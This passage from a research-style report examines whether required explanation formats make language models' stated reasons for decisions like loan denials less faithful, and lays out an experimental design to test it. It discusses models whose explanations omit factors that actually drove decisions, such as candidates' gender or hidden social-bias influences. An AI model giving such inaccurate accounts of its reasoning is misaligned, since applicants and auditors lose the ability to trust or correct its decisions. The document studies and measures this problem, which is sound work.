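Luo and colleagues describe a method, the removal wrapper, that is meant to bring the decision closer to the explanation, whereas asking for more reasons is meant to bring the explanation closer to the decision. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. A helper model then deletes from the question any facts that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this second answer and its explanation. In the nursing example, the explanation never credits gender, so the helper deletes the candidates' genders and the model chooses again without them.

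Luo and colleagues tried this on questions with planted hints and on questions designed to reveal social bias. Their faithfulness score is a correlation like the one Matton and colleagues use. A hidden factor is one with a much larger effect, relative to the other facts in the question, than its citation rate suggests.

| Questions and model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Hidden factors before | Hidden factors after |
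|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.87 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.92 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Social bias, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 15 | 16 |
| Social bias, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 12 | 6 |
| Social bias, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 19 | 10 |

The hint results are impressive but come from an easy case. Each prompt contained only a question and a hint, and the researchers chose questions where the hint had already changed the answer. On the social bias questions, the before and after uncertainty intervals overlap for all three models. Qwen3.5-9B still had as many hidden factors as before, apparently because the facts credited in its explanations varied between runs. The helper therefore deleted different facts each time, and the resulting variation in the questions produced new hidden influences.

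The method does not correct unsound citations, since a fact wrongly credited in the explanation stays in the question. Luo and colleagues partly solved this by also having the model split each question into parts and answer them separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, the combination reduced the number of overcredited facts from 25 to 12.

The wrapper also needs a second model, at least one more query and a helper that reads explanations correctly. Deleting one fact can change the meaning of what remains. The most serious drawback may be that the second answer can differ from the first, and Luo and colleagues didn't report whether answers became more or less accurate. Deleting gender from a hiring decision is an improvement, but if a model's explanation leaves out an applicant's large debts, the wrapper will delete those too, and the lender may approve a loan the applicant can't repay.

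A required format would make this worse. If it allowed only four reasons, the wrapper would delete every fact beyond those four. If the form had no entry for loan length, the model would have to decide without knowing how long the loan was. The notice would omit fewer of the facts behind the decision, but only because the form would partly determine which facts the lender considers. The wrapper therefore seems best suited to free-form explanations, or to facts that should never affect the decision.

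### Comparing the designs

A lender that wants a standard form has several ways to reduce its harm.

| Design | What it could prevent | Main risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "Other" field | Citing the nearest wrong reason | The explainer ignores it or overuses it | Argument only |
| Permission to say that no listed reason fits | Citing the nearest wrong reason | The applicant gets no reason | Argument only |
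| A list with no limit on its length | Omissions | More unsound citations | Evidence from models explaining external rules |
| Free text, then coding into categories | The list's influence on the explanation | The coder picks the nearest wrong category | Evidence that coding can be accurate, but only argument that it improves faithfulness |

Nobody seems to have tested whether the first two designs make language models' reasons more faithful. The evidence from people isn't encouraging, since survey respondents rarely went beyond the listed answers and YouTube used the keyword "other" for everything it tagged. A model might be more willing to say that no listed reason fits, because that is easier than writing a new one. A US lender couldn't give an applicant that answer, because the law requires specific reasons, but it could pass the case to an employee. The lender could also count these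 cases to see when its list needed a new entry.

If the list of reasons has no length limit, the lender could try to remove unsound citations by changing each cited fact and checking whether the decision changes. This works for a scorecard if the change is large enough to matter, but in cases like the public housing one, the software would have to change more than one fact at a time.

Coding free text afterward worked well in Arunkumar V's study. A language model recorded which facts each explanation cited as reasons. The author also labeled 200 of the explanations by hand, and the two sets of labels led to the same verdict on recourse 95% of the time. But the categories were the facts in the case, so the coder always had a precise match. When Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use the EU's broader moderation categories, its labels were often unreliable. A lender's list of reasons probably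 falls between the two in precision. In any case, the lender should keep the original text so that an auditor can find cases in which "loan too long" was coded as "income insufficient".

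## How could one test whether a format moves reasons away from causes?

An experimenter could have a language model deny a set of loan applications, change facts in each application to find out which ones drove the denial, and then have the model explain every denial in several formats. If the model's checklists identify those facts less accurately than its letters about the same denials, the checklist format is probably responsible. Research on language models' explanations already includes most parts of this experiment.

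### Finding out what drove each decision

Take the German loan application again, and suppose the experimenter wants to study loan length, which form C-1 doesn't list. An intervention test compares how often, over many runs, the model denies the loan at 48 months and at 18:

effect of loan length = share denied at 48 months − share denied at 18 months.

The experimenter should set thresholds before reading any explanations. For example, loan length might count as a driving factor if its effect is at least 40 percentage points and as inert if its effect is below 5. Cases in between could be left out. The experimenter should then confirm the result with a second batch of runs, because a search of hundreds of applications for large effects will find some that are due to chance.

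The inert cases are controls that show how often the model cites loan length when it made no difference. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* why a test needs such controls. An older test counted only how often explanations mention words that changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input. Luo and colleagues' hint measure has the same gap, since it covers only questions where the hint changed the answer.

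Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into short texts and reran each model in a fresh conversation. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word. They recorded how often explanations mentioned the inserted words, both when the words had changed the answer and when they hadn't.

A good control includes a fact that looks like a plausible reason for the decision but doesn't affect it. For example, the model might deny an applicant because of unpaid debts, when the 48-month loan requested is so small that its length makes no difference. The experimenter should also test the loan's length after removing the debts. If the length then causes a denial, either fact was enough by itself to cause one, as in the public housing case, and the length wasn't inert.

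Each model needs its own set of cases. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that an insertion may influence one model but not another.

### One decision, several explanations

After the model denies a loan, the experimenter makes several copies of the conversation and asks for the reasons in a different format in each.

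| Format | Reasons available | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | Anything, in the model's own words | The baseline |
| Complete list | 20 reasons, including loan length | Whether a list changes the stated reasons even when the right one is available |
| Incomplete list with "Other" | 20 reasons without loan length, plus an open line | Whether the model uses the open line |
| Incomplete list without "Other" | The same 20 reasons and no open line | What the model cites when it can't give the right reason |

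The incomplete lists replace loan length with another reason, so that all three lists have the same number of printed entries. The experimenter should shuffle the entries for each case, since a model might favor those near the top.

The last format doesn't let the model name loan length, so counting that omission reveals nothing about the model. The useful evidence is whether the model leaves the form blank, cites a smaller factor that did affect the decision, or cites one that had no effect. To tell whether a cited factor affected the decision, the experimenter also has to measure the effects of the other facts in the application.

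The experimenter could separate the effect of a list from the effect of a limit on reasons by adding a letter with a limit but no list, and then trying limits of one, two and four reasons in both the letter and the list. The experimenter should also vary the breadth of the categories, for example from "length of loan" to "terms of the loan" to "details of the application". A model may choose a broad category correctly more often only because the category covers more, so the experimenter should record both whether the category was correct and whether a reader could identify loan length from it.

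If the saved conversation includes the model's chain of thought, the model can copy its reasons from there, and the experiment tests how well each format preserves them. If the experimenter removes the chain of thought, the model has to produce its reasons again. Both versions are worth running, but every format in a comparison should use the same version.

### More mentions can mean less information

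Suppose the experimenter compares free-form letters with the complete list and gets these invented results.

| | Free form | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Names loan length when it mattered | 60% | 75% |
| Names loan length when it did not matter | 10% | 50% |
| Difference | 50 points | 25 points |

Judged only by omissions, the list is better, because it leaves out loan length in 25% of the cases where it mattered, compared with 40% for the letter. But the list also cites loan length in 50% of the cases where it didn't matter, compared with 10% for the letter. A mention is therefore less informative in the list, where loan length is cited 25 percentage points more often when it mattered than when it didn't, compared with 50 points in the letter. If loan length mattered in half of all cases, a letter that names it would be right 86% of the time (60 out of 70), and a ticked box 60% of the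 time (75 out of 125).

This list does slightly worse than adding reasons at random. Suppose someone added loan length to a random 44% of the free-form letters that didn't mention it. The free-form letters would then mention it in 50% of the cases where it didn't matter, the same as the list, but in 78% of the cases where it did.

A format might also look better or worse only because it asks for more or fewer reasons. To deal with this, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive and plotted the two mention rates for each. They summarize the resulting curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to what mattered and 1 if they match it perfectly. With only one point per format, the area is

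(1 + difference) / 2,

or 0.75 for the letters and 0.625 for the list. Varying the limit on reasons would add more points and make the comparison fairer.

### Comparing the same decisions

Now suppose loan length caused 200 denials, and the model explains each one twice, once in free form and once using the incomplete list with an "Other" line. This number is also invented.

| | Named on the list form | Not named on the list form | Total |
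|---|---|---|---|
| Named in free form | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Not named in free form | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The model names loan length in 60% of the free-form explanations and 20% of the forms, a difference of 40 points. Both formats explain the same denials, so the analysis should use the pairs. Let p₁₀ be the share of denials for which only the free-form explanation names loan length, p₀₁ the share for which only the form does, and n the number of denials. The formula for the variance appears in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, and its square root is the standard error:

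d = p₁₀ − p₀₁ = 0.425 − 0.025 = 0.40

standard error = √{[(p₁₀ + p₀₁) − d²] / n} = √[(0.45 − 0.16) / 200] ≈ 0.038

95% interval = d ± 1.96 × standard error ≈ 0.325 to 0.475.

The drop is therefore between about 32.5 and 47.5 points. Treating the two formats as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from about 31 to 49 points.

This simple interval can be unreliable, especially in small samples. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations in which other methods, including one by Tango, performed best. The formula also assumes that the denials are independent, so the true uncertainty could be larger if the experimenter made the 200 cases by editing each of 50 applications in four ways. To account for this, Siegel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the original examples, keeping all the edits of each one together.

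The 40-point drop covers only cases in which loan length mattered. Suppose that in the control cases the model names loan length in 10% of the free-form explanations and 2% of the forms. The informative measure is the difference between the naming rate when loan length mattered and the rate in the control cases. It falls from 50 points (60 − 10) for free-form explanations to 18 (20 − 2) for forms, a format effect of −32 points.

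### When the format comes before the decision

Some lenders may have the model fill in a form before it decides. Saving the decision doesn't work here, because the form may have influenced it. The experimenter has to measure again which factors drive the decision under each format, by giving the model both the original and the edited application with each form.

Suppose the model denies the loan 80% of the time at 48 months and 30% at 18 months when it reasons freely. When it first fills in a checklist that omits loan length, it denies the loan 80% of the time at 48 months and 75% at 18 months. The checklist has reduced the effect of loan length from 50 points to 5, so a notice that doesn't mention loan length now omits a factor with little effect on the decision. An experimenter who assumed the 50-point effect still applied would wrongly conclude that the notice left out the main reason.

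The change in the decision is a separate result and may matter more to the lender. In this invented example, shortening the loan usually gets the applicant approved without the checklist but rarely does with it.

### What could distort the results

Because a model's stated reasons can vary between runs, the experimenter should request several explanations in each format and also compare free-form explanations with one another. If random variation were the only cause of the disagreements in the paired example, about as many denials would name loan length only on the form as only in free form. The actual split is 5 to 85. McNemar's test measures this imbalance:

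(85 − 5)² / (85 + 5) ≈ 71,

far above the value of 3.84 that random variation would exceed only 5% of the time. Consistent explanations aren't necessarily faithful, however. In tests by Bolla and colleagues, DeepSeek's model did best at citing concepts that affected its answers but scored lower on giving similar explanations each time.

A ticked box is easy to record, but someone has to judge whether a letter gives loan length as a reason or only mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much that judgment can matter. Young used three automated methods to check whether the same 10,276 chains of thought acknowledged a hint. A program that searched for set phrases counted 74.4% as acknowledging it. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the program missed raised the figure to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging separately, counted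 69.7%.

The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. In a typical case, a model wrote that a professor had suggested B, then analyzed the problem and also arrived at B. The phrase search counted this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude judged that the model hadn't given the professor's opinion as a reason. For hints of this type, the program with the panel found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. One of the 12 models ranked first under one method and seventh under another. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

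Such errors could create a false format effect because they mostly affect the letters. If the coder misses a fifth of the letters that name loan length, a true rate of 75% appears as 60%. That alone could explain why the list seemed to name loan length more often in the first example, though not its extra unsound citations. To reduce this problem, the experimenter could turn each ticked box into a sentence, mix the sentences with the letters, and use the same coders for both. Young recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range of results. People should also check a sample.

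Cheah and colleagues tracked how long the explanations were and what share of their words came from the prompt, to catch explanations that merely copied the input.

Edits can make an application unnatural or contradictory. Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural 5% of their random insertions because many produced odd sentences. Changing the term of a 5,096-mark loan from 48 months to 18 reads naturally, but it raises the monthly payment from about 106 marks to 283, ignoring interest. If the application also states the payment, leaving it unchanged creates a contradiction, and updating it changes two facts at once.

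The experimenter therefore has to decide which facts should change together. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses a causal graph, a diagram of which facts affect which, to create test cases with consistent changes. It also distinguishes a fact's effect on one case from its average effect across many. A denial notice concerns one applicant, so the effect on that applicant matters more. If the experimenter can't separate loan length from the monthly payment, the best option may be to treat them as one factor and accept either as a faithful reason.

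The conclusion can also depend on the measure, as it did when an auditor compared credit notices in different ways. Some studies report the correlation between whether a factor mattered and whether the explanation names it. If a and b are the mention rates when the factor did and didn't matter, and k is the number of cases in which it mattered divided by the number in which it didn't, then Siegel and colleagues' formula gives

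correlation = √k (a − b) / √{(ak + b)[(1 − a)k + (1 − b)]}.

Suppose explanations on a short form mention loan length in 30% of the cases where it mattered and 2% of the cases where it didn't, while those on a long form mention it in 60% and 20%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the correlation between mentioning loan length and its mattering is higher for the long form (0.41 compared with 0.38). If there are 20 cases where loan length didn't matter for every one where it did, the correlation is higher for the short form (0.33 compared with 0.21), even though the rates of mention for each form are the same as before.

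Siegel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data. Very few of their insertions changed a model's answer, only 1.4% on one dataset, so unsound citations lowered the correlation sharply and concise explanations had an advantage. Reporting both mention rates avoids this problem. The experimenter should also choose the main measure before seeing the results.

### Objections to existing tests

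Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Their position paper contains no experiments, but its objections are a useful check on the design.

They object that a model's answers vary between runs, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. This design addresses that objection by repeating the runs. They also note that tiny changes to a prompt, even removing a comma, can change the answer, so an edit to loan length might seem to matter only because it altered the text. The experimenter can check for this by making edits that should have no effect, such as changing punctuation or the application number, and counting loan length as a driving factor only if its effect is clearly larger.

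Explanations are also sensitive to the wording of the request. A difference between one prompt for a letter and one for a checklist might come from the wording rather than the format, so each format needs several differently worded prompts. If the results from two letter prompts differ as much as the results from a letter prompt and a checklist prompt, they don't show a format effect.

Many tests delete part of the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model may then rely on its general knowledge and, for example, still judge a review positive after every positive word is gone. Replacing a 48-month term with an 18-month term avoids deletion, though general knowledge could still influence the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that artificial text may contain patterns that a model can exploit. Where possible, the experimenter should either change a single number in a real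 application or use pairs of real records that barely differ, as Mayne and colleagues did, instead of having a language model rewrite the application.

Another objection is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The design therefore records the decision before asking for an explanation or, when the form comes first, measures how much the decision changes.

An experiment on inputs and outputs can show which format's reasons better match the facts that affected the decision. It can't settle the hardest objection, which is that language models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection.

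Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should also study whether explanations help people act, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They recommend fixed output structures, among other safeguards, to make models less likely to distort the results of other explanation methods. This assumes that a format can improve faithfulness, which this experiment would test.

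### FaithLM, CC-SHAP and NeuroFaith

Other methods could check the results in different ways. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test an explanation by contradicting it. If a model denied a loan because 48 months was too long, the experimenter could add a statement to the application that 48 months is an acceptable length and see whether the decision changes. The score is

f(X) − f(X with the contrary statement),

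where f(X) is the model's output for input X.

Adding a statement that contradicts the model's stated reason can test reasons that aren't facts in the application, such as "limited financial cushion", which the experimenter couldn't edit directly. But the added statement may change the answer even if the explanation was unfaithful. *FaithLM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a model that correctly answers that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer. When the prompt states that similar poles attract, the model answers that they can. It may just have accepted the new premise. A useful control would be to contradict reasons the model didn't give and check whether its answer changes less often.

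The method also rewrites explanations repeatedly to raise this score, so a high score after rewriting is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

CC-SHAP, from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It calculates both sets of contributions with Shapley values and measures their similarity:

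CC-SHAP = cosine similarity of (contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation).

The score runs from −1 to 1. If "48 months" contributed heavily to a denial but hardly at all to the letter, the score would be lower. The method doesn't need a coder to interpret the letter, and its scores varied little when the researchers repeated the test. Results from other tests varied widely for the same model and dataset. Llama 2 7B, for instance, passed between 1% and 65% of cases, depending on the test.

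But a high CC-SHAP score doesn't show that the explanation names the right reason. A letter denying that the loan's length mattered would also depend on the words "48 months". The calculation hides parts of the input at random, so Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection to deletion still applies. The calculation also takes around four minutes per example. CC-SHAP therefore seems more useful for finding letters that need a closer look than for deciding which format is better.

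Methods that examine a model's internal states come closer to the process behind a decision. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) extracts the concepts that an explanation cites and then looks for them inside the network. For example, if a model names Sweden as the home country of the director of the film *Persona* and its explanation mentions Ingmar Bergman, the researchers check whether they can detect Bergman in the model's internal states before it answers. When the models answered questions of this kind correctly, the researchers could detect the right intermediate step only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may have used shortcuts, or the method may have missed the step.

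In one test of text classification, researchers weaken a concept inside the network and check whether the probability of the answer changes. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts cited in the model's explanation that prove important in this test. For Gemma-2 9B, the score was 96% when the model classified news articles correctly, but 56% when it classified legal documents correctly.

This score covers only the concepts that the explanation cites, so it can reveal unsound citations but not omissions. To compare formats, the experimenter would have to test loan length in every case, whether or not the explanation mentioned it. The test has to change the internal concept, not just detect it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that the concepts active during a chain of thought overlapped substantially with those active when the model answered directly, but the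 overlap didn't establish that they caused the answer. Some concepts that did matter never appeared in the written reasoning.

Testing internal concepts also requires access to the model's internals and, for NeuroFaith's classification method, labeled examples of each concept. A lender that rents a model from another company will usually have neither. If the results of such a test matched the results of editing the application, they would strengthen the evidence for a format effect.

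### A smaller test for a lender or auditor

A lender could start with one factor that its form lists and one that it doesn't. For each, it could find 100 denials in which the factor mattered and 100 in which it was present but had no effect, then compare explanations of each denial on the existing form and in an ordinary letter. That would require 800 explanations, plus the runs needed to find the cases. With 100 pairs and the same proportions as in the paired example, the margin of error would be about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of 40 points but not one of 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 450 pairs.

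If a scoring model made the decision, the lender could calculate each factor's effect directly. It could then test whether the staff or language model writing the notice named the same factors on the form as in a letter. Employees would remember their first explanation, so the lender should randomly assign each of their cases to one format.

An outside auditor would need the lender to rerun its model on edited applications, because the notices alone don't show which factors affected the decisions. The auditor should choose the cases and thresholds, and run the formats in random order on the same version of the model. The auditor should also test factors that nobody expects to matter. Siegel and colleagues mention research on hiring, loan and university decisions in which eight models' explanations left out influences such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

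If the difference between the two mention rates is smaller on the form than in the letters, and this holds across several factors and prompt versions, that would be evidence that the format is harmful. Comparing the four formats would help identify the cause. If the complete list performs as well as the letters but the incomplete list with "Other" performs much worse, the problem is the missing reason, and the lender can add it. If the complete list also performs worse than the letters, having to choose from a list is harmful. If the letter with a limit performs as badly as the complete list with the same limit, the limit is probably the cause.

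A format could also help. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether an inserted word had changed their decisions. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention those words when explaining their decisions. A form that asked such a model about each factor directly might therefore reveal more than a letter. The form would be an improvement only if the model more often named factors that affected its decisions, without a similar rise in how often it cited factors that didn't.

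A small sample could show no difference even if the form does harm, so the lender should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, say 5 points, and judge the form acceptable only if the whole confidence interval for the format effect lies above −5. An interval from −12 to 8 would be inconclusive. An interval from −3 to 4 would be good evidence against a substantial harmful effect, at least for that model, form and set of factors.
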